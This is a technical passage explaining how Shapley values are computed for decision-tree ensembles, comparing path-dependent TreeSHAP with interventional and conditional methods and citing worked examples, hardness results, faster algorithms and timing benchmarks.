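Liu and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees to prove a result about large samples. Each feature is either low or high, and the prediction is 10 if they match and −5 otherwise. Both are low in 20% of the data, both are high in 60%, and each mixed combination accounts for 10%. For an instance with two low features, the Shapley value of the first feature is 4.25 if the tree tests it first and −1.25 if the tree tests it second. Even the sign of the value therefore depends on the order of the tests.

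The average prediction is 7, so the two Shapley values must add up to 3. Because the features play identical roles in this example, any value function that doesn't depend on the tree's structure gives each of them 1.5. Examples are the conditional expectation and the interventional value function, which Liu and colleagues target.

As the number of training rows grows, the path proportions approach the population proportions, so the Shapley value from the first tree approaches 4.25 rather than 1.5. Statisticians call such an estimator *inconsistent*. This is unrelated to the consistency property that the Saabas method lacks. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with two features whose correlation was only 0.3, increasing the training set from 500 to 5,000 rows didn't reduce the error of the path-dependent values. Averaging over more of the actual rows did reduce the error.

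They also compared the two approaches using XGBoost models for 96 benchmark datasets. In 33 of the datasets, the importance of the main effects and interactions differed by more than 30% between path proportions and the actual rows. For the Adult income data, for instance, averaging over the rows gave prime working age a slightly positive interaction effect for husbands and an effect near or slightly below zero for wives. With path proportions, the effect was zero for both. These comparisons show that dependence between features often matters in practice, but they don't measure the distance from the conditional expectation, because they use the interventional value function as the reference.

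### Why the recursion has no exact repair

An obvious fix is to count the matching rows in the training data for each coalition. Computing a single $v(S)$ this way takes only one pass through the data, but combining all $2^M$ coalitions is hard because TreeSHAP's shortcuts no longer work.

Suppose a tree tests only $X_1$ and predicts 1 if $X_1=1$ and 0 otherwise. At the instance (1,1) in the six-row dataset, the recursion gives $X_1$ the whole difference of 1/2 and $X_2$ nothing. With conditional expectations, knowing that $X_2=1$ raises the average prediction from 1/2 to 2/3, so the Shapley values are 5/12 for $X_1$ and 1/12 for $X_2$, even though the tree never uses $X_2$. A feature off the path is no longer a null player, so we can't drop it from a leaf's formula. The multiplier for one feature also depends on which other features are known, so a leaf's weight isn't a simple product.

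Van den Broeck and colleagues determined how hard the exact calculation is under different assumptions about the data. If the features are independent, computing Shapley values is no harder, up to a polynomial factor, than computing the model's average prediction. Their proof for binary features resembles the integral form of the Shapley value. Imagine that each feature takes the instance's value with probability $z/(1+z)$, and that we otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. With $n$ features, the average prediction is then

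$$E_z=\frac{1}{(1+z)^n}\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k\sum_{|S|=k}v(S)$$

Computing $E_z$ for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives a system of linear equations for the totals of $v(S)$ at each coalition size. To find one feature's Shapley value, we solve this system for coalitions of the other features twice, once with the feature fixed in the model at the instance's value and once with it fixed at the other value. For each coalition size, we multiply the difference between the two totals by the probability that the feature takes the other value to get the sum of the feature's contributions to coalitions of that size. Adding these sums with the usual Shapley weights gives the Shapley value. $E_z$ is easy to compute for a tree because every input reaches exactly one leaf and, under independence, the probability of reaching a leaf is a product of feature probabilities. Exact Shapley values therefore take polynomial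 time for trees and sums of trees. They remain hard to compute for logistic regression even under independence, because computing its average prediction is #P-hard.

Trees lose this advantage when the features depend on one another. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard under naive Bayes distributions, in which all the other features depend on one feature but are otherwise independent. This holds even for a model that returns the value of one feature. If the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, the problem is #P-hard, again even for models that depend on only one feature.

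We can see where the hardness comes from by looking at an instance whose features all equal 1. A row matches a coalition $S$ if it has a 1 in every column in $S$. Let $m(S)$ be the number of matching rows. Van den Broeck and colleagues translate the dataset into a logical formula with a variable for each row and each feature. For every 0 in the dataset, the formula requires that the variable for its row or the variable for its column be true. Suppose we make the variables of the features in $S$ false and those of the other features true. Every row with a 0 in one of the columns in $S$ must then have a true variable, while the variables of the matching rows can be either true or false. The number of ways to satisfy the formula is therefore

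$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}2^{m(S)}$$

For the six-row dataset, this is $2^6+2^3+2^3+2^2=84$. For datasets in general, computing this sum is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for exact conditional Shapley values could also be used to compute the sum in polynomial time. So no correction to TreeSHAP can make it exact for the training data in polynomial time, unless every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm. With only a few features, one can still enumerate all the coalitions.

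### Estimating the conditional expectation

With continuous features, averaging over exactly matching rows wouldn't be useful anyway, so a practical method has to group similar rows. Suppose the instance is a training row that shares no feature value with any other row. Once one feature is known, the instance is the only matching row, so $v(S)$ equals the model's prediction for it for every non-empty coalition. The first feature added then gets the whole difference from the average prediction, and averaged over all orders, every feature receives the same Shapley value, whatever the model.

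Amoukou and colleagues use the tree's own leaves for this. Instead of requiring a row to have the instance's exact values, their *leaf estimator* requires only that the row pass the leaf's tests on the known features. Let $N(\ell)$ be the number of rows at leaf $\ell$, and let $N_S(\ell)$ be the number of rows in the whole dataset that pass the leaf's tests on the features in $S$. If the instance itself passes those tests, the leaf's weight is proportional to

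$$\frac{N(\ell)}{N_S(\ell)}$$

The weights don't always add up to 1, so the estimator divides them by their sum. In the counterexample of Van den Broeck and colleagues, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which is correct.

The estimator can still be biased. Suppose the tree that predicts 1 if both features equal 1 tests $X_1$ first and stops if $X_1=0$. Given $X_2=1$, the leaf for $X_1=0$ has a ratio of 3/6, because it has three rows and no test on $X_2$. The leaf for (1,1) has a ratio of 2/3. The ratios add up to 7/6, and dividing by this sum gives the second leaf a weight of 4/7. The correct weight is 2/3, and the recursion gives 1/2. The Shapley values are 0.38 for $X_1$ and 0.29 for $X_2$, compared with 0.42 and 0.25 from the recursion. The leaf estimator reduces the effect of the tree's structure in this case but doesn't remove it. The bias disappears in large samples if the leaves become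 small enough that the distribution hardly varies within them.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data, because the correct conditional expectations are rarely known for real data. They generated 10,000 rows with five normally distributed features, a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, and an outcome linear in the features. They then trained a random forest and explained its predictions for 1,000 new rows. Since they knew the distribution, they could estimate the true Shapley values accurately by simulation.

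For each prediction, Amoukou and colleagues divided the error in each Shapley value by the size of the true value and added the results for the five features. The mean total was 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. True values near zero can inflate these relative errors, so the rankings are also informative. TreeSHAP recovered 86% of the top three features and the leaf estimator 94%, compared with an average of 60% for choosing three of the five at random. In a second experiment, they varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99. TreeSHAP performed well when the features were independent, and the leaf estimator was more accurate as the dependence increased.

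The leaf estimator needs the data, and its running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. A fast version calculates each leaf's contribution separately, using only the features on its path, but the printed pseudocode leaves out the division by the sum of the weights. The table shows running times for XGBoost models with default settings:

| Dataset | Features | Predictions explained | Leaf estimator | TreeSHAP |
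|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 13 | 506 | 8.8 s | 0.13 s |
| Adult | 12 | 1,000 | 64 s | 3.3 s |
| Simulated linear data | 500 | 1,000 | 65 s | 0.10 s |

Amoukou and colleagues also propose an estimator for categorical features that counts exact matches and approaches the correct values as the dataset grows. For continuous features, they first sort the values into ten bins of equal size. Five features then have 100,000 possible combinations of bins, many of which contain few rows or none.

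Zhou and colleagues instead replace the path proportions. At each split, they train small models to predict a row's branch from the known features. At the root of the six-row tree, such a model could learn that $X_1=0$ has probability 2/3 when $X_2=0$. Training a separate model for every coalition would take too long, so they choose a few features closely related to the split and train one model for each non-empty subset of them. Three features, for example, require seven models. This would still be a lot of work for an ensemble with thousands of splits, so they apply the method to a single shallow tree that approximates the original model. The explanation therefore also contains the error of this approximation.

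### What the values are exact for

The path-dependent value function defines a precise game, even though it isn't the conditional expectation. It gives the tree's average prediction when each test of an unknown feature is replaced by a random choice of branch, with probabilities equal to the branches' shares of the training rows at that node. The computed Shapley values are exact for this game, apart from rounding errors.

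If the covers count rows, the recursion always gives the correct value when no features are known, which is the average prediction over the training rows, and when all features are known, which is the model's prediction. The 53-point difference between the person's prediction and the average in the example tree is therefore correct. Dependence between age, income and smoking can affect only how the Shapley values divide those 53 points, so checking that the values add up to the right total can't reveal errors caused by this dependence.

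How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know what income reveals about a person's likely prediction needs the conditional expectation, and the path-dependent value can be far from it. For someone who wants to know which features the model uses, the drawback of conditional expectations is that they can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Path-dependent values never do this, but when features are strongly dependent, the way these values rank the features may depend on the order of the tests as well as on the model's predictions.

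The method's main practical advantages are that it needs no data and is fast. A bank that receives a trained model from another company can explain the model's predictions without access to the confidential customer records used for training. The bank also doesn't have to decide which rows to use for comparison. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5. Explaining 8,000 predictions took 0.09 seconds with path proportions, while the fastest method that averaged over 8,000 actual rows took 1.26 seconds.

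## Averaging over background rows instead

The interventional value function keeps the tree and its leaves but replaces the path proportions with data. For each coalition, we take the known features from the instance and the others from a background row, run the tree on this mixture, and average the predictions over all the rows. With $m$ background rows $r^{(1)},\dots,r^{(m)}$ and a model $f$,

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,\;r^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

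Because Shapley values are linear, we can compute them for each background row separately and average the results. For a single row, each leaf's contribution has a simple closed formula.

### One row and one leaf

Each feature on a leaf's path falls into one of four groups:

- If the instance and the row both pass all the leaf's tests on the feature, it makes no difference whether the feature is known.
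- If only the instance passes, the mixture can reach the leaf only when the feature is known. Let $a$ be the number of these features.
- If only the row passes, the mixture can reach the leaf only when the feature is unknown. Let $b$ be the number of these features.
- If neither passes all the tests, no mixture reaches the leaf, and it contributes nothing.

In the leaf's game, a coalition therefore has the leaf's value if it contains all $a$ features of the second group and none of the $b$ features of the third. Every other coalition has value 0. The remaining features are null players, so only the order of the $a+b$ features in the second and third groups matters.

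A feature that only the instance passes raises the game from 0 to the leaf's value if the other $a-1$ such features came earlier and all $b$ features of the third group come later. This happens in $(a-1)!\,b!$ of the $(a+b)!$ orders. A feature that only the row passes lowers the game from the leaf's value to 0 if all $a$ features came earlier and the other $b-1$ come later. The contributions are therefore

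$$\phi_{i,\ell}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\cdot\text{value of }\ell & \text{if only the instance passes on } i\\[10pt] -\dfrac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\cdot\text{value of }\ell & \text{if only the row passes on } i\end{cases}$$

Lundberg and colleagues published interventional TreeSHAP, the algorithm based on these weights, without proving it correct. Laberge and Pequignot proved its correctness in 2022. They also extended the algorithm to treat a group of one-hot columns as a single player, which the SHAP package did not support.

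Suppose the instance is the non-smoker aged 30 with an income of 40, and the only background row is a smoker aged 60 with an income of 25. The example tree predicts 90 for the instance and 10 for the background row.

| Leaf | Value | Only the instance passes | Only the row passes | Age | Income | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | age | income | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 90 | age, income, smoking | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |
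| C | 40 | income | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | – | age | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 60 | age, income | smoking | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| **Total** | | | | **40** | **30** | **10** |

Leaf C requires an age above 35 and at most 50. The instance's age passes only one of these tests and the row's age passes only the other, so the leaf contributes nothing. The totals add up to 80, the difference between the two predictions.

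Laberge and Pequignot point out that values of this kind answer contrastive questions, such as why a model assigns person A a higher risk of stroke than person B. The question therefore depends on which background rows are used. If they were all people over 50, the baseline would be 10 instead of 37, and the Shapley values would add up to 80 instead of 53.

### The six-row dataset

The model that predicts 1 if both features equal 1, and 0 otherwise, has only one leaf with a non-zero value. For the instance (1,1), the rows of the six-row dataset contribute as follows:

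| Background row | Number of rows | Only the instance passes | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | $X_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | $X_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **1/3** | **1/3** |

The result is the same whichever feature the tree tests first, because $v(S)$ depends only on the model's predictions and the background rows. With path proportions, the feature at the root received 5/12 and the other received 1/4.

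The conditional and interventional expectations give the same Shapley values here, although their value functions differ. Given $X_1=1$, the interventional value is 1/2, while the conditional value is 2/3, because the interventional expectation takes $X_2$ from all six rows.

### Path proportions as imaginary rows

A background row affects a leaf's contribution only through the features on which it passes. Rows with the same pattern of passes and failures at a leaf are interchangeable there, so we need only the share of rows with each pattern. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) uses this to compute both interventional and path-dependent Shapley values with one algorithm, Woodelf. For interventional values, Woodelf counts the background rows with each pattern. For path-dependent values, it calculates each pattern's share from the covers, treating a row's passes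 and failures as independent events whose probabilities are the path proportions.

We can check this at leaf B, where the instance passes every test. If a row fails on $a$ features, each of them receives $1/a$ of the leaf's value. A row that passes the age tests contributes nothing to age. According to the path proportions, 60% of the imaginary rows fail on age, and they have the following patterns for the other two features:

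| Income and smoking | Share of these rows | Age's part of the leaf's value |
|---|---|---|
| passes both | 0.5 | 1 |
| passes one | 0.4167 | 1/2 |
| passes neither | 0.0833 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 0.7361, the same number that TreeSHAP obtained by counting coalitions. Multiplying it by 0.6 and by the leaf's value of 90 gives 39.75, as before.

With real background rows, we get the shares in the middle column by counting rows. If most people over 35 in the data had high incomes, more of the rows that fail on age would pass on income, and age's part of the leaf's value would be larger. Path proportions can't reflect this because they multiply the features' probabilities.

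### Faster algorithms for many rows

Interventional TreeSHAP traverses each tree once for every pair of an instance and a background row. Where the two take the same branch, the algorithm follows only that branch. Where they take different branches, it follows both and records which of the two took each. In the worst case, it visits all $L$ leaves of a tree and updates up to $D$ features at each leaf, so explaining $n$ instances with $m$ background rows and $T$ trees takes $O(nmTLD)$ time.

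*Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) removed the product $nm$ with an algorithm called PLTreeSHAP. The algorithm first sends every background row down all branches of the tree and counts how many rows have each pattern of passes and failures at each node. It then uses these counts to explain each instance. At every test it needs at most three cases, because the fourth, in which neither the instance nor the rows pass, contributes nothing. A tree of depth $D$ therefore takes up to $3^D$ steps per instance, however many background rows there are.

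In their tests, interventional TreeSHAP took 8.38 seconds to explain 100 instances for a model with 500 trees of depth 4, using 1,000 background rows. PLTreeSHAP used all of the roughly 6,100 training rows and took 0.38 seconds to count the patterns and 0.09 seconds to explain the instances. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and about 387,000 background rows, counting took 207 seconds and explaining another 100 instances took 7.6 seconds.

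FastPD, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, calculates the values $v(S)$ themselves. For each leaf and each subset $S$ of the features on its path, it lists the background rows that would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its tests on $S$. If the instance passes the tests on $S$, the leaf's weight in $v(S)$ is the length of this list divided by $m$. For the leaf (1,1) in the six-row dataset, the list for the empty set has two rows, the lists for $X_1$ and $X_2$ have three each, and the list for both has six, so the weights are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Explaining another instance requires no further pass through the data.

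If we have every $v(S)$, we can also separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. Liu and colleagues give an example in which $v(\varnothing)=5$, $v(X_1)=10$, $v(X_2)=3$ and $v(\text{both})=12$. Knowing $X_2$ alone lowers the prediction by 2, but its interaction with $X_1$ adds 4. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so the Shapley value of $X_2$ is $-2+2=0$. Someone who saw only the Shapley values might conclude that $X_2$ had no effect.

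Woodelf, like PLTreeSHAP, counts the background patterns once. For each feature at each leaf, it then builds a matrix that holds the leaf's contribution for every pair of instance pattern and row pattern. Multiplying this matrix by the share of background rows with each pattern gives one number per instance pattern. To explain an instance, Woodelf only has to find its pattern at each leaf and look up the numbers. These steps suit processors that apply one operation to many numbers at once.

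Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on network-intrusion data, with about 3 million instances to explain, 4.9 million background rows and an XGBoost model of 100 depth-6 trees. The eight-year figure is their estimate.

| Value function | SHAP package | Fastest earlier CPU method | Woodelf, CPU | Woodelf, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 51 min | 373 s | 96 s | 3.3 s |
| Interventional | 8 years | 44 min | 162 s | 16 s |

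On an ordinary processor, using all the background rows thus took less than twice as long as using path proportions. For shallow trees and large batches, speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer path-dependent values, although they still need no background data.

Deep trees remain difficult because a leaf at depth $D$ has up to $2^D$ patterns for the instance and as many for the row, and $3^D$ of the combinations can have non-zero contributions. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) replaces the factor $3^D$ with $2^D$ but adds a factor of $D$. If the instance and the row both pass on a feature, the leaf's game is the sum of the game in which only the instance passes on it and the game in which only the row does, because every coalition either contains the feature or doesn't. Part of each matrix is therefore the sum of two other parts, and the program doesn't need to multiply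 by it separately.

The timings are for explaining 118,108 predictions with 472,432 background rows, using LightGBM models with 100 trees trained on a fraud-detection dataset. The times for the SHAP package, and those marked with an asterisk, were extrapolated from smaller runs.

| Tree depth | SHAP package | PLTreeSHAP | Woodelf | WoodelfHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s |
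| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 h | 58 min | 104 s |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 h* | 36 h* | 285 s |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | out of memory | 3 h |

The growth with depth is still exponential. Wettenstein and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can take time proportional to $m+n$ and also be polynomial in the depth. The quadrature methods for path-dependent values avoid this exponential growth, and at depth 21 the SHAP package's path-dependent code was faster than WoodelfHD's.

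The table below compares the running times. $F$ is the number of distinct features in a tree.

| Algorithm | Preparing the background rows | Explaining $n$ instances |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | – | $O(nmTLD)$ |
| PLTreeSHAP | $O(mTL)$ | $O(nT3^DD)$ |
| FastPD | $O(mT2^{D+F})$ | $O(nT2^{D+F})$ |
| Woodelf | $O(mTL+TL3^DD)$ | $O(nTLD)$ |
| WoodelfHD | $O(mTL+TL2^DD^2)$ | $O(nTLD)$ |

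### How many rows are enough

People often save time by averaging over a random sample of the background rows. Zern and colleagues compared Shapley values from such samples with those from the full background data, using models whose leaves contain linear functions instead of constants. With 100 rows, the average $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 and 0.95 on two datasets but only 0.79 on the third. With 1,000 rows, it was at least 0.98 on all three.

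Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 96 datasets shows how such sampling errors compare with the errors of path proportions. They measured the importance of each main effect and interaction by its average absolute size over the rows, and compared the effects that at least one method ranked in its top five. They used FastPD with all the background rows as the reference.

| Method | Datasets with a difference of more than 30% |
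|---|---|
| Path proportions | 33 |
| FastPD, 50 rows | 18 |
| FastPD, 100 rows | 9 |

Estimates from even 50 rows were thus closer to the reference than estimates from path proportions in the training data. This choice of reference gives FastPD an advantage, because a sample of rows estimates the same quantity as the full set, while path proportions estimate a different quantity when features are dependent.

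In simulations by Liu and colleagues with two correlated features, 100 rows were not always enough for accurate estimates. They suggest computing the values with 100 rows, then with 200, and using more rows if the results differ noticeably.

Their timings show how much time such samples save for methods that process every pair of instance and background row. The faster of the two such methods took 4.9 seconds with 1,000 instances and 1,000 background rows, and 295 seconds with 8,000 of each. FastPD and PLTreeSHAP stayed below 1.3 seconds.

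### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Interventional values equal those based on conditional expectations if the features are independent. Zern and colleagues summarise the dispute over dependent features by saying that interventional values emphasise the model more, while conditional values emphasise the data more.

For the tree that tests only $X_1$ in the six-row dataset, $X_2$ had a Shapley value of 1/12 under conditional expectations. Its interventional Shapley value is zero because changing $X_2$ never changes the tree's output.

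Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued for interventional values in 2020 on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers a program receives as inputs. A person's age may affect their income, but changing the number in the program's age field doesn't change the number in its income field. To find an input's effect on the output, we should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they usually do. This is an intervention in the sense of causal inference, and it gives the average over background rows. Conditioning on age would also change the distribution of income, and so would credit age with effects that the program produces from income. Liu and colleagues largely agree with this argument.

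It settles the matter only for questions about the program. If we use the model to learn how the features relate to the outcome in the world, the dependence between age and income may be part of what we want to know.

The main objection to interventional values is that they rely on predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur. Filling in a 20-year-old's work experience from an older person's row can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The training data didn't determine the model's prediction for such a person, but the prediction still affects the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues reply that the model's behaviour outside the data can be of interest when the aim is to understand the model, but they accept that this behaviour can distort conclusions about the world.

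The same property makes manipulation possible. Suppose two features always have the same value, which is 0 for half the rows and 1 for the other half. One model returns $X_1$ and another returns $X_2$, so they make the same prediction for every real person. At the instance (1,1), the Shapley values are:

| Value function | Model that returns $X_1$ | Model that returns $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 for $X_1$, 0 for $X_2$ | 0 for $X_1$, 1/2 for $X_2$ |
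| Conditional | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |

A lender that didn't want to appear to use $X_1$ could switch from the first model to the second. The interventional value of $X_1$ would fall to zero without a change in any applicant's decision. The two sides disagree about whether this is deception. The second model doesn't use $X_1$, and its decisions would differ from the first model's if the relationship between the two features changed. But as long as that relationship holds, applicants get the same decisions from both models, and the conditional values are the same too.

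Conditional values have the opposite weakness. They would give $X_1$ a share of the credit even if the lender had never collected it and had used only $X_2$. This can help an auditor looking for stand-ins for a protected characteristic, but it is misleading as a description of the model's inputs.

Interventional TreeSHAP also computes interventional values exactly in polynomial time from a set of background rows, whereas conditional values usually have to be estimated. The interventional version therefore seems the better default for explaining what a trained tree ensemble does with its inputs, provided that representative background data are available and the features aren't so strongly dependent that most of the mixtures are unrealistic.

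### What the libraries return

Since version 0.47, the tree explainer in the Python package SHAP has defaulted to "auto", which gives interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. Before that, the default was "interventional". To explain a classifier's probabilities instead of its raw scores, users need the interventional method.

The package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows, but Liu et al. and Nadel and Wettenstein both report that the package uses no more than 100. According to Nadel and Wettenstein, it takes the first 100 rows of a larger dataset without telling the user. These rows may be unrepresentative if the data are sorted, for example by date or outcome, so it is safer to draw a random sample before passing the data to the explainer.

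Liu and colleagues note that XGBoost and LightGBM natively return path-dependent values. The tree explainer in shapiq also uses path proportions by default, and it offers an interventional mode for users who provide a reference dataset.
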